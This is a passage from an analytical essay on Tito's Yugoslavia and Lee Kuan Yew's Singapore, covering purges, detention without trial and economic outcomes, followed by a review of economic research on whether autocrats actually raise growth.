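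Schooling and health care were free, and both education and health improved. The share of people aged ten and over who could not read fell from about a quarter in the 1948 census to about a tenth in 1981. Infant mortality fell from nearly 120 deaths per thousand births in 1950 to a little over 30 in 1980. Many poor countries made large gains in these decades, so not all of this improvement was the government's doing.

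However, the economic gap between richer and poorer regions widened, even though the government taxed the richer republics to help the others. *Regional development under socialism* (2017), another paper by Kukić, finds that this happened because the poorer regions fell behind in employment and productivity. By the late 1980s, income per head in Slovenia was seven or eight times that in Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia.

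Spruk and colleagues tried to estimate how Slovenia would have done without Yugoslav socialism by comparing it with a "synthetic" Slovenia, a combination of other countries whose income had closely followed Slovenia's before 1943. The real Slovenia was far behind in 1948, had caught up by the early 1970s, and was about 52% behind by 1992. But Hong Kong makes up half of the synthetic Slovenia, and a trading port under colonial rule is an odd stand-in for a small Alpine republic. When they used only countries that were democracies soon after the war, chiefly Japan and Italy, Slovenia was less than a tenth behind in 1980. That is a respectable result for Tito, but it covers only the richest republic, and the collapse after 1980 raises the question of how durable the prosperity was.

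Some of Yugoslavia's prosperity under Tito depended on borrowing. Foreign debt grew nearly eightfold during the 1970s and reached around $20 billion by the early 1980s. Oil prices jumped in 1979, and rising interest rates in the lending countries made the debt much more expensive. Tito's successors had to impose harsh austerity, and real personal incomes fell by about 30% between 1979 and 1983. Tito did not cause the oil shock, but his government had left the country badly exposed to it.

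### The purges of 1971–72 and the plan for his succession

By the late 1960s, younger communists in several republics wanted to modernise the economy and reduce the party's control. In Croatia, Savka Dabčević-Kučar and Miko Tripalo led the Croatian Spring, a movement that demanded more autonomy and a larger share of the foreign currency Croatia earned. Nationalists joined the movement, and in November 1971 students went on strike. Tito summoned the Croatian leaders to his hunting lodge at Karađorđevo, and they resigned within two weeks. The party expelled thousands of members, and courts jailed hundreds of people.

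A year later he turned on the leaders of the Serbian party, Marko Nikezić and Latinka Perović, who were liberals and opposed Serbian nationalism. Most speakers at a long meeting of Serbian party officials supported them, but Tito, then 80, kept up the pressure until they resigned. The episode shows how little the party's own institutions could do against him.

The purges may also have ended the best chance of fixing the economy. In 1970 the party's Central Committee accepted draft plans to free up capital markets and let new firms enter, which might have eased the hiring problem. Kukić, drawing on the memoirs of the historian and politician Dušan Bilandžić, reports that the leadership dropped the plans amid the tensions of 1971. The purges are better evidence of Tito's aims than the break with Stalin is, because he removed popular reformers whose success might have reduced the party's control.

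He then gave the republics much of the autonomy that the Croatian leaders had wanted. Under the 1974 constitution the federal government still controlled monetary policy, but it needed the republics' agreement, which in practice gave each of them a veto. Serbia's two provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina, gained almost the same powers as republics, which many Serbs long resented.

The constitution also provided that Tito's office would end when he died and a collective presidency would take over. It had one member from each republic and province, plus the head of the party until 1988, and the chair passed to a different republic or province each year. The plan addressed a fear of Serb domination, which many Croats and others remembered from the kingdom of Yugoslavia between the wars. The handover in 1980 went smoothly.

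### Did he hold Yugoslavia together, or leave it unable to cope?

The argument that Tito held Yugoslavia together rests on his role as arbiter. When republics or party factions quarrelled, he could impose a decision, which nobody could do after his death in 1980. Vanden Borre's *The role of identity politics in the disintegration of Yugoslavia* quotes an observer who warned in 1978 that Tito's death could have "severe and immediate repercussions". The effects came more slowly, but in the 1980s the republics failed to agree on serious economic reform. In May 1991 Serbia and its allies blocked the Croatian member's turn to chair the presidency, leaving the country without a head of state for weeks.

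Critics can use the same facts to argue that Yugoslavia needed an arbiter because Tito had prevented other ways of settling disputes. Voters never had a competitive election for the whole country, in which politicians might have gained by appealing across national lines. The republics held their 1990 multiparty elections separately, and the political scientists Juan Linz and Alfred Stepan think it mattered that no federal election came first. Dragović-Soso's review of the competing explanations, *Why Did Yugoslavia Disintegrate?*, points to evidence that many ordinary people still wanted some kind of Yugoslavia, but they had no federal election in which to vote for it.

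This criticism seems right about institutions, but it is harder to show that the reformers Tito purged would have saved the country.

The Croatian leaders of 1971 wanted a looser federation, which might have broken up sooner. Dragović-Soso treats the question as speculative but thinks it deserves more research than it has received.

Other explanations give Tito a smaller part. Two other communist federations, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, also broke up between 1991 and 1993, and neither had depended on a leader like Tito. The political scientist Valerie Bunce argues that all three had given their republics the borders, institutions and local elites they needed to become separate states. She thinks Yugoslavia's break-up was violent partly because it had done this the most, so that the republics confronted each other rather than a weakened centre. If she is right, the federal structure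 mattered more than Tito's death, though he had approved that structure.

Debt made the quarrels between the republics worse. Susan Woodward, another political scientist, argues that the austerity demanded by Western lenders turned ordinary disputes about money into disputes about the constitution. Richer republics resented paying for poorer ones and began to withhold taxes from the federation. The end of the Cold War then removed the West's main reason for supporting Yugoslavia, just as communism was losing its appeal. Tito was partly responsible for the debt, but he could hardly have planned for the end of the Cold War.

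Nationalism was much older than Tito's rule. The historian Ivo Banac holds that the Serbian and Croatian national ideologies had largely formed before Yugoslavia existed and were incompatible. If so, no ruler could have done more than delay the country's breakup. Dragović-Soso finds this too deterministic because people had alternatives at each stage. Families had also passed down memories of the Ustasha's mass killing of Serbs. Tito's party restricted public discussion of the wartime massacres, and nationalists in the 1980s could exploit memories that historians and journalists had never been free to examine.

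Politicians then chose how to use these grievances. Most scholars give a central role to Slobodan Milošević, who took control of Serbia in 1987, but they disagree about whether he planned the break-up or improvised. The wars of the 1990s killed well over 100,000 people. Tito had been dead for a decade, and the leaders who started and fought the wars bear the main responsibility. The wars may also contribute to nostalgia for Tito's rule. In a Serbian survey cited by *Socialist Legacies in the Contemporary Development of the Serbian Economy* (2022), 81% of respondents called the socialist period the happiest.

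The evidence supports a limited criticism of Tito, that he left a state that was bad at settling serious disputes without him. The rotating presidency guarded against another ruler like him, but with the vetoes in place, the state needed such a ruler to break deadlocks. In Turkey, by contrast, İnönü had inherited enough power to let an opposition compete. Yugoslavia's last effective prime minister, Ante Marković, wanted multiparty elections for the whole federation in 1990, but he needed the republics' agreement and never got it.

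## Lee Kuan Yew's rule in Singapore: whether he was a dictator, and what he achieved

Lee Kuan Yew was a Cambridge-educated lawyer who made his name in the early 1950s by representing trade unions and student activists against the British colonial authorities. In 1954 he helped found the People's Action Party (PAP). He became prime minister in June 1959, when Singapore gained control of most of its own affairs, and held the office until 28 November 1990. Unlike Atatürk and Tito, he led his party into elections that it could have lost, but he also imprisoned many of the people who might have beaten him.

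### How he won power and nearly lost it

The PAP, an alliance between Lee's English-educated circle and left-wing union leaders such as Lim Chin Siong, who brought it the support of Chinese-speaking workers, won 43 of 51 seats in 1959. An earlier government had jailed several of these leaders without trial. Lee demanded in 1956 that it try them in open court or release them, and in 1959 his party refused to take office until the British freed eight of them. But *The long shadow of Operation Coldstore*, an essay in the Singaporean magazine Jom, quotes a British file recording that he privately thought it "essential" to keep the detention order.

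Other detainees stayed in prison, and the alliance broke down over them. In 1961 the PAP lost two by-elections, and Lee expelled the left-wingers. They formed the Barisan Sosialis (Socialist Front) and took an estimated 80% of the party's members with them. Philip Moore, the deputy British commissioner, thought Lee was "quite certain he would lose a general election" and was considering provoking the British into suspending the constitution to stop his rivals from forming a government.

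Lee was counting on a merger with neighbouring Malaya, whose anti-communist government would then control internal security. In September 1962 he held a referendum that offered three forms of merger but no option to reject it. The Barisan asked its supporters to cast blank ballots. About 71% of voters chose the government's version, and 25% left the paper blank.

### Operation Coldstore

Early on 2 February 1963 the police arrested more than a hundred politicians, trade unionists, journalists, teachers and students, including almost all the Barisan's leaders. The usual count is 113, but some writers give more than 120, which Jom's *The long shadow of Coldstore reference list* traces to a list compiled by Loh Miaw Gong, a former detainee. A council of British, Malayan and Singaporean representatives approved the operation, so Lee did not act alone.

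Burhan Gafoor, a Singaporean diplomat, set out the government's case in New Mandala's *Response to Poh Soo Kai's Allegations*, a letter answering one of the detainees. He wrote that at least seven of the Barisan's sixteen central committee members were known communists or had belonged to the communists' underground Anti-British League. About forty Barisan cadres discussed armed struggle in September 1962, and the party supported an armed revolt in Brunei that December. Gafoor's strongest evidence comes from the communist leader Chin Peng, who wrote that Coldstore "shattered our underground network throughout the island". The historian Kumar Ramakrishna also rejects the claim that the communist threat was over by the 1960s, according to RSIS's *Revisiting Operation Coldstore* (2015).

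Critics can also quote Chin Peng, who denied that his party ever controlled the Barisan. Jom adds that the cadres who discussed armed struggle decided to keep to constitutional methods, and that the police found no weapons in the detainees' homes. Lord Selkirk, the British commissioner, wrote that Lee was "probably very much attracted to the idea of destroying his political opponents", though by late December 1962 Selkirk also wanted arrests. The strongest evidence of a political motive is that Lee tried to add people to the arrest list from the parties of the two men who had beaten the PAP in the 1961 by-elections, and Singapore's own security police objected.

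Communists were probably active in the Barisan, and Lee probably also wanted to get rid of his rivals. Trials could have separated conspirators from ordinary socialists, but the government held none. The police gave the detainees labels ranging from "communist" to "fellow traveller", and as the Lowy Institute's *Operation Coldstore* points out, nobody ever proved any of these labels in court.

Seven months later, with most of the Barisan's leaders in prison, the PAP won 37 of 51 seats on about 47% of the vote. The Barisan still took a third of the vote and 13 seats.

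### Detention after independence

Singapore joined the federation of Malaysia in September 1963, quarrelled with its leaders over race and politics, and had to leave in August 1965. From then on, Lee's government could detain people without asking the British or the Malaysians. The Internal Security Act let it hold a person without trial for up to two years and renew the detention as often as it liked. Jom estimates that over a thousand people were jailed without trial between 1959 and 1990.

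Chia Thye Poh was detained the longest. A physics lecturer and Barisan member of parliament, he resigned his seat in October 1966 as part of his party's boycott. The next day he led about thirty supporters on an illegal march to Parliament to demand an election and the release of detainees. Three weeks later the police arrested him and 22 others. The others went free after signing a promise to renounce violence and cut their ties with the communists. Chia refused to sign because doing so would have implied that he had once advocated violence.

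He spent 23 years in detention. The government then confined him to a one-room guardhouse on the resort island of Sentosa, made him pay rent for it, and lifted the last restrictions only in November 1998. Requiring his signature for release made him responsible for clearing himself of a charge that no prosecutor had ever had to prove, though the government's defenders can say that he could have signed and gone home.

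In 1987 the government arrested 22 people, many of them Catholic social workers and young professionals, and accused them of a Marxist conspiracy to overthrow the state. One of them, Chew Kheng Chuan, later recalled an officer slapping him fifty times until he bled. When nine former detainees publicly retracted their confessions in 1988, the government arrested eight of them again. Goh Chok Tong, Lee's successor, disclosed years later that a senior minister, S. Dhanabalan, had left the cabinet because he was uneasy about the case.

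In December 1988 Singapore's Court of Appeal ordered the release of four of the detainees and held that judges could examine whether the government had good grounds for a detention. The police immediately rearrested all four. In January 1989 Parliament, where the PAP held 80 of 81 seats, changed the constitution and the Act so that judges could review little more than whether the government had followed the correct procedure.

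### How to hold elections and limit competition

Lee's government held elections on time, and nobody has shown that it falsified the count. It restricted competition mostly before polling day, by affecting who could stand, what voters could read and how votes turned into seats.

Detention removed some candidates, and other opponents chose not to run. The Barisan boycotted the 1968 election, and the PAP won all 58 seats, 51 of them uncontested. The party held every seat until 1981, when J. B. Jeyaretnam, a lawyer, won a by-election. In 1986 a court convicted him over his party's accounts and sentenced him to a month in jail and a fine large enough to cost him his seat. Two years later, in a separate case, the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court of appeal, restored his right to practise law. It found that he had suffered a grievous injustice, but he did not get his seat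 back.

Defamation suits worked in a similar way. Lee sued opponents repeatedly and always won. Singapore's law bars bankrupts from Parliament, so heavy damages could end a political career. In *Interview by MM Lee Kuan Yew with Seth Mydans* (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, 2010), Lee told the New York Times journalist that a leader who lived modestly and honestly had to defend his name, and that by suing he exposed himself to cross-examination. He noted that opponents who attacked his policies in Parliament faced no suits. That is a fair defence of suing over a false accusation of theft, but it doesn't explain why someone bankrupted by losing such a case should be kept out of Parliament.

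The press gave voters little help in judging these disputes. In 1971 the government detained four senior staff of a Chinese-language daily and withdrew the licence of the *Singapore Herald*. A 1974 law made newspaper companies issue special shares, each with 200 votes on hiring and firing, to people the government had approved. The government later cut the permitted circulation of foreign publications whose coverage it objected to, reducing *The Asian Wall Street Journal* from about 5,000 copies to 400.

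The voting system also helped the PAP dominate Parliament. A party wins a seat in Singapore by coming first in a district, so an opposition whose support is spread evenly can win many votes and almost no seats. In 1988 the PAP took 80 of 81 seats with 63% of the vote. That year it also merged some districts into larger ones, where parties had to field teams of three with at least one member from an ethnic minority. The change guaranteed minorities seats in Parliament, but it also made it harder for small parties to compete.

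Elections still put some pressure on Lee. In 1984 the government gave the children of highly educated mothers priority in school admissions, because Lee worried that educated women were having too few children. The PAP's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points that December, and the government soon dropped the scheme.

### Was he a dictator?

Lee also had colleagues who could disagree with him. Goh Keng Swee, an economist, directed much of the industrial policy and built up the army. He later recalled pressing for a clean break when he negotiated Singapore's exit from Malaysia, although Lee had hoped for a looser federation. In 1984 the younger ministers chose Goh Chok Tong as their future leader, and Lee later said publicly that he had preferred someone else. This check weakened because most of the founders had left the cabinet by the end of the 1980s, some at Lee's urging.

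Singapore's courts enforced contracts reliably, even when one party was foreign, and companies trusted them. Businesses could also appeal to the Privy Council in London throughout Lee's premiership. The same judges gave political opponents much less protection, partly because Parliament could change the law when a ruling went against the government.

In *Culture Is Destiny*, his 1994 interview with Lee for *Foreign Affairs*, Zakaria called Singapore's government a "soft" authoritarian regime that had at times not been so soft. That seems about right. Unlike an absolute ruler, a dominant elected leader can still lose office if enough voters or colleagues turn against him, however much he has tilted the contest. Lee was a dominant elected leader in most of what he did, including housing, schools and taxes. But he had something very close to absolute power over the people he chose to detain,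 especially after the changes of 1989. It is therefore incomplete to call him a dictator without qualification or to describe Singapore as simply a democracy.

Most of what people admire in Singapore came from the part of Lee's government that had to face voters. These good results are evidence for unchecked power only if they depended on the detentions and the restrictions on opponents, as Lee believed they did.

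### Income, housing, health and corruption

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | about $2,300 (1960) | about $14,000 (1990) |
| Share of people in public housing | 9% (1960) | 87% (1990) |
| Life expectancy | about 65 (1960) | about 75 (1990) |
| Infant deaths per thousand births | 35 (1960) | 7 (1990) |
| Corruption ranking | none exists | third cleanest of 41 countries (1995) |

(Incomes are in the same adjusted 1990 dollars as the figures for Turkey.)

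Singapore's income per head rose about sixfold in thirty years, which very few countries have matched, and Zakaria noted that by 1994 it was higher than Britain's. The country started out less poor than is often claimed. Salem Press' *Lee Kuan Yew* describes an impoverished colony with racial friction, unemployment and virtually no natural resources, but Singapore was already a major port, and Zakaria ranks it in 1965 with Chile, Argentina and Mexico. Three decades later, its income per head was four or five times theirs.

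Housing changed daily life most. The government set up a housing board in 1960, bought land compulsorily, often well below the market price, and moved people from crowded shophouses and wooden villages into new flats. Landowners lost money, and some villagers had to move against their will. From 1968 workers could use their compulsory savings to buy a flat, and by 1990 nearly nine in ten households owned their home. From 1989 the government also limited the share of each ethnic group in every block so that neighbours would mix. Lee was proud of this policy, and it fits his claim that he wanted a country in which the Chinese majority did not mistreat minorities.

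Corruption is harder to measure, because Transparency International published its first international ranking only in 1995. Lee's conduct is better evidence. A 1960 law gave investigators wide powers to search bank accounts and treat unexplained wealth as evidence. In 1986 they questioned Teh Cheang Wan, the minister for national development, about two bribes. Teh asked to see Lee, who refused to meet him until the investigation was over, and Teh killed himself. Lee could have protected his colleague and avoided a scandal, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about honest government. But the investigators reported to the prime minister's office, so they would have been a weak safeguard against a dishonest prime minister.

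Some of his policies went wrong. In 1972 the government began telling couples to stop at two children and penalised larger families. Fertility fell below the replacement level within about five years, but the campaign lasted until the mid-1980s. Fertility also fell steeply in other fast-growing Asian economies, so the policy only partly explains why Singapore's population is ageing. The detainees and their families suffered more. According to Jom, almost all the people arrested in Coldstore went straight into solitary confinement. Poh Soo Kai, one of the detainees, wrote that many suffered physical torture and that quite a few went mad.

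### Lee's defence and the "Asian values" dispute

Lee defended his rule by pointing first to Singapore's weakness. In the International Herald Tribune's 2007 *Excerpts of Minister Mentor Lee Kuan Yew's Interview*, he called the country an improbable story that "should not exist". In 1965 it had no hinterland and suddenly had to defend and support itself. Race riots had killed dozens of people the year before. He thought a state in that position could not survive disorder that a larger one could.

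He justified detention to Mydans on the same grounds. He said the communists had "killer squads" and would have taken over if he had not fought them. But he also said leaders had to be locked up because they were "confusing the people" with claims that the government was destroying Chinese education. A threat of murder is a serious reason to detain someone, at least until a trial, but the second reason would let a government jail almost any effective critic of its school policy. Neither reason fits Chia's march of thirty people very well, and the threat of communist violence was much weaker by 1987.

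Lee (1992), in *Speech by Mr Lee Kuan Yew, Senior Minister of Singapore*, told an audience in Tokyo that "the real objective is good government", by which he meant honest and effective rule that keeps people fed, housed, healthy, educated and safe. He argued that a country needed economic development first, and that democracy might follow. He pointed out that Britain gave some graduates and businessmen extra votes until 1948, and that the United States did not suspend the literacy tests that kept black citizens from voting until 1965. This history is a fair reply to Western governments that expected new states to become full democracies at once. It fits Singapore less well, because Singaporeans had already held a competitive election in 1959, when they were much poorer. Lee also said that good government provides the rule of law in place of the arbitrary will of individual rulers, and detention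 without trial is difficult to reconcile with that standard.

In the interview with Zakaria, Lee also argued from culture. He said East Asians see a person as part of a family and want an orderly society before wide individual rights. He gave the example of a law that let the police demand a urine test from anyone who seemed to be on drugs and send those who failed for treatment. He was "not intellectually convinced" that one man, one vote was best, and suggested two votes for men over forty with families. Zakaria remained sceptical and asked whether Confucian culture, if it explained East Asia's boom, did not also explain the four centuries of stagnation before it.

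Kim Dae-jung answered Lee later that year. He had opposed South Korea's military rulers, who once sentenced him to death, and he became the country's president in 1998. Kim (1994) argued in *Is Culture Destiny?* that Asia had democratic ideas of its own. The Chinese philosopher Mencius taught, almost two thousand years before Locke, that people could overthrow a king who governed badly, and Confucian scholars had a duty to rebuke an erring ruler. Kim also thought Lee was wrong to say that Eastern governments left family life alone, since Singapore regulated even chewing gum. He concluded that the main obstacle to democracy in Asia was the resistance of authoritarian rulers.

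Kim overstated some of this. He praised the founder of the Qin dynasty for fair laws, though the Chinese have traditionally remembered him as a tyrant, and he called Singapore a near-totalitarian police state. He also wrote that policies to protect people from social change "will never be effective if imposed without consent", which is hard to believe given Singapore's housing programme. His argument about culture has held up better, because South Korea and Taiwan have both sustained competitive democracies since then.

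In the lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the Indian economist Amartya Sen (1997) also disputed the claim that authoritarian rule speeds up growth, which he called the "Lee hypothesis". He objected that it rested on a few chosen cases. Botswana, a democracy, was among the world's fastest-growing countries. Statistical studies had mixed results, and on balance he found it hard to reject the view that political rights have no effect on growth either way. He listed the policies that economists credited for East Asia's success, such as schooling, land reform and openness to trade, and thought none of them required a harsh government. He added that democracy matters most when things go wrong, because leaders who face elections and a free press have strong reasons to prevent a disaster such as a famine.

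Sen thought Asia was too varied to have one set of values. He quoted Confucius's advice on serving a prince, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him", and the edicts of the Indian emperor Ashoka, who in the third century BC urged tolerance of all sects. Sen admitted that Asian traditions also contain much praise of order, but so do the writings of Plato and St Augustine.

Sen's evidence shows that countries in general can grow without authoritarian rule, but not whether Singapore could have done so in 1965. Lee might reply that his argument was always about one fragile island, and he told Zakaria that he did not think there was an Asian model as such. The appeal to Asian values still fails, because the dispute was largely among Asians. Lee settled it by detaining his opponents, mostly Singaporeans who wanted to criticise their own government.

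### Did good government outlast him?

Lee resigned voluntarily in 1990, unlike Atatürk and Tito, who both died in office. But he led the party for another two years and stayed in the cabinet until May 2011, first as Senior Minister and then as Minister Mentor. In 1988 he had told Singaporeans that he would get up from his grave if he felt something was going wrong. His elder son, Lee Hsien Loong, became prime minister in 2004. The years from 1990 to 2011 therefore show that he could share power, but they give little evidence of how the system would work without him.

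Lee Kuan Yew left the cabinet within two weeks of an election in which the PAP's share of the vote fell to 60%, its lowest since independence. Since then Singapore has stayed rich, healthy and well run. Transparency International ranked it the third least corrupt country in its 2024 index, and that year a court jailed a former transport minister, S. Iswaran, for accepting expensive gifts from businessmen. In May 2024 Lee Hsien Loong handed over to Lawrence Wong, who is not a member of the Lee family. Lee Kuan Yew left a much sturdier state than Tito did, and its competence evidently did not depend on him.

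His party has also kept many of his methods, in milder forms. The New York Review of Books described a session of Parliament in 1995 as "parliamentary theater", in which a minister answered questions about an execution with a long speech praising the judges. Lee's successors kept suing critics for defamation, and a 2019 law lets ministers order corrections to online statements they consider false. The government can still detain people without trial, though since the 1980s it has used this power mainly against suspected spies and terrorists. It has not opened its security files on Coldstore, and a 2015 survey cited by the Lowy Institute found that only about one in six Singaporeans had heard of the operation.

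Voters can now elect a real opposition, which won ten seats in 2020 and again in 2025. They have never replaced the government, so nobody knows whether the PAP would leave office quietly or whether officials would serve another party just as well. Lee did not trust voters with that choice, and he had the constitution changed so that from 1993 a separately elected president could block a government from spending the country's reserves. In 2006 he said that without this safeguard, a "freak" election result would force the army to step in within two or three years.

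## How to tell a ruler's effect from luck and circumstance

Singapore became rich under Lee Kuan Yew, but it's hard to know how much he contributed, because nobody can observe how it would have done without him. Economists have tried to estimate what difference rulers and systems of government make by comparing growth before and after rulers died unexpectedly, counting how many autocrats (rulers who face few or no checks) had unusually good or bad records, and following countries that changed their system. Most of this work is about income, so it is little help in judging whether a ruler deserves credit for honest officials or safe streets.

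### Why a selfish autocrat might still build roads

A respectable argument is that even a selfish ruler gains by making his country richer. Olson took it from a villager in southern Italy, who thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong (*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, 1993).

Olson imagined a land of roving bandits who take whatever they find and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. If one bandit drives out the others and settles down, he can take a share of every harvest, so he gains when harvests grow. He will leave people enough to make work worthwhile, stop others from robbing them, and pay for public goods, such as roads, that raise output. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit. His example was Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord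 of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to those bandits.

How much such a ruler spends on the public depends on his share of the country's income, which gives him what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in it. Suppose he collects a third of all income in taxes. A dollar spent on a road then pays him back only if national income rises by at least three dollars. He will build a road that adds four dollars for each dollar spent but refuse one that adds two, although the country would gain from both. He will also raise taxes until a further increase would shrink the economy enough to reduce his revenue. A ruling majority in a democracy would stop sooner, because its members also earn wages and profits, which fall when taxes discourage work. Olson admitted that lobbies and small parties in a democracy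 can have far narrower interests than a king.

The ruler's incentive weakens if he doesn't expect to stay in power for long. Someone who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than a year's taxes on it. Even a secure autocrat can't convincingly promise never to do this, because no court could hold him to the promise, so people invest less. Nobody can guarantee an orderly succession either, since anyone with the power to install the next ruler could also remove the present one. Olson concluded that a strong dictator with unusually good policies can bring extraordinarily fast growth, but that it lasts for only one or two dictators' reigns. *No Country for Old Men*, a study of dictators from 116 countries, provides some evidence for his point about time, since growth slowed as a dictator's time horizon shortened.

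The Marginal Revolution post *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that real stationary bandits, such as Stalin and Mao, did not behave like profit-maximisers. Olson had partly allowed for this, since he thought autocrats did their subjects the most harm by pursuing military power, prestige and territory. But the objection is still serious, because even a ruler who expects to rule for life can ruin his country through a mistaken policy.

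If Olson is right, growth is also poor evidence of benevolence, because a greedy ruler who felt secure would want it too. The claim that Lee meant well therefore needs evidence besides Singapore's income, such as his refusal to protect a minister accused of taking bribes.

### What happens when a ruler dies in office

Comparing growth before and after a change of leader can mislead, because growth itself affects who stays in power. Coups are less likely when the economy is doing well, so a slump may bring down a leader who did nothing to cause it.

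Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office of illness or in accidents. The timing of these deaths is close to random, so a recession is unlikely to have caused the change of leader. They left out assassinations, which the state of the country may provoke. They found 57 suitable deaths between 1945 and 2000 and compared average economic growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, ignoring the year of the death.

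Growth always varies from one five-year period to the next, so they asked whether it changed more than usual around these deaths. A simplified version of their calculation shows how this gives an estimate of a leader's effect. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 6 percentage points. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would then have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 2 × 6² ÷ 5, or 14.4. Around the deaths the variance was 31% higher, an excess of about 4.5. The leader who died and the one who followed each account for half of that excess, or about 2.2, which has a square root of about 1.5. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Over twenty years, that would make a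 country about a third richer than it would be under an average leader.

The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 points, and Jones and Olken detected none for democratic leaders. Among autocrats it was clearest where there were no political parties, though that finding is based on only nine deaths. Income per head in China grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique it shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year.

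This is good evidence that individual autocrats affect growth, but not that they raise it, because the method measures only how much a ruler differs from his successor, and a bad ruler's death counts as much as a good one's. The average change in growth after the deaths was close to zero, and after the deaths of autocrats growth rose slightly, by 0.4 points. The study also doesn't test the three leaders directly, because Atatürk died before its period begins, Lee left office alive, and Tito is not on its list of deaths.

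The effects may also fade. *Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) reanalysed the same deaths and found that only about a third of a country's unusual growth in the five years after a death carried over into the next five. Easterly pointed out that matching Lee's success means growing three or four percentage points faster than the world average for decades, much more than a fading effect of 1.5 points could explain.

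### How rulers can matter when autocracy does no better

Individual autocrats can have large effects on growth even if autocracy brings no advantage on average, because gains under good rulers can offset losses under bad ones. Suppose two democracies, where courts and parliaments restrain whoever is in charge, each grow by 2% a year. Of two autocracies, one has a gifted ruler and grows by 4%, while the other has a ruinous ruler and doesn't grow at all. Both systems average 2%, although only the autocrats affected growth.

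Easterly reports that economists had found no robust difference in average growth between autocracies and democracies, but much more variation among autocracies, which therefore supplied most of the very fast growers. He doubted that good and bad rulers caused most of this variation, because growth varied more within an autocrat's time in office than between one autocrat and the next. Autocracies also tend to be poorer, more dependent on commodity exports and more prone to civil war, all of which make growth erratic whoever is in charge.

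Easterly used a simulation to see how much of the apparent difference between rulers could be noise. He kept the real dates on which autocrats took and left office but replaced their countries' growth with random numbers that contained no leader effects. The simulated autocrats still seemed to differ, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 5.7 in the real data for 1858 to 2004. In a second dataset, covering 1952 to 1999, the standard deviation was 2.9 in the simulation and 3.3 in the real data. Real differences between autocrats remain after this correction, but they are much smaller than they appear in the raw records.

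Chance alone can make a ruler look responsible for rapid growth. Suppose 200 autocrats have no effect on growth, and their countries' average growth rates vary by chance around 2% a year, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. About 2.3% of a bell curve lies more than two standard deviations above the average, which here means growth above 7%. We should therefore expect four or five of the 200 rulers (2.3% of 200 is 4.6) to preside over growth that fast, and a biographer could probably find something in the character of each to explain it. About as many will see their economies shrink by more than 3% a year.

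Lucky autocrats also become better known than failed ones. Easterly counted ten developing countries whose income per head grew by more than 4% a year between 1960 and 2008. Nine were autocracies, but his sample included 89 autocracies, so only about one in ten succeeded. Another ten autocracies failed severely. One of the 13 democracies succeeded and none failed badly, though 13 is too few to prove much. *The New York Times* ran about 42,000 articles on the average successful autocracy in those years and about 5,700 on the average failed one. Most readers have heard of Lee, but fewer will remember Jean-Bédel Bokassa, who crowned himself emperor of Central Africa in 1977 at an estimated cost of $30 million. NYU Development Research Institute's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* suggests that autocrats like Bokassa are as common as those like Lee.

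To avoid choosing cases by their fame, we have to count all the rulers. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) examined 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Its broad definition of autocracy included partly democratic governments such as Singapore's. The study attributed all the growth during a ruler's time in office to him, then counted the rulers whose countries had grown significantly faster or slower than average. If rulers made no difference, about 2.5% should fall into each group by chance.

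About 22 rulers (3.3%) had significantly fast growth, too close to the 2.5% expected by chance to tell apart from luck. About 45 (6.8%) had significantly slow growth, which is more than the 16 or 17 that chance would produce. Successes were still no more common than chance would predict when Rizio and Skali looked only at rulers who had lasted more than ten years, or allowed nine years for policies to work. Growth was much the same before and after the successful autocrats took office, so they seem mostly to have benefited from growth that was already under way. Under the unsuccessful autocrats, growth fell after they took office.

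The results count against the belief that absolute power often makes countries richer, but they don't prove that good autocrats never exist. Growth is so noisy that a test like this could hardly distinguish five or six good autocrats from none. Some of the failures may also have inherited worse conditions than the average country, but growth fell after they took power, so inherited conditions are unlikely to explain all the failures.

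Even a good ruler is hard to identify from growth figures. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found few that were statistically significant. They adapted their method from research on schoolteachers, where a teacher with one excellent class may have had bright pupils. Researchers therefore credit a teacher or ruler with only part of an unusual result, and with a smaller part when luck could easily have produced it.

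Jones and Olken's figures give a rough idea of how large that part might be. Suppose a country's growth averages five points a year more than expected over a ruler's ten years in office. Differences between leaders have a variance of 1.5², or about 2.3, while luck gives a ten-year average a variance of 6² ÷ 10, or 3.6. The ruler's share is 2.3 ÷ 5.9, a little under 40%, so the best guess is that he contributed about two of the five points. Luck evens out more over a longer rule, such as Lee's thirty years, but a longer record doesn't separate the ruler's effect from that of his country's lasting advantages, such as a good harbour.

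### Democratisation, one-man rule and inflated figures

More recently, *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) also challenged the view that the two systems do equally well on average. It estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% in the long run. Earlier comparisons had understated democracy's benefits because dictatorships often collapse during a slump and leave the new government to deal with it. The paper therefore accounted for how each economy had been doing beforehand. One version of the analysis, described in a passage quoted in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, compared countries that became democracies with countries that seemed just as likely to, given their economic record, but did not.

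The economic benefit of democracy takes a long time to appear. Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years the new democracies were not appreciably richer than non-democracies, and that the gap reached about 20% only after 25 years. That is roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year, which is worth having but small enough that some autocracies will still outgrow most democracies.

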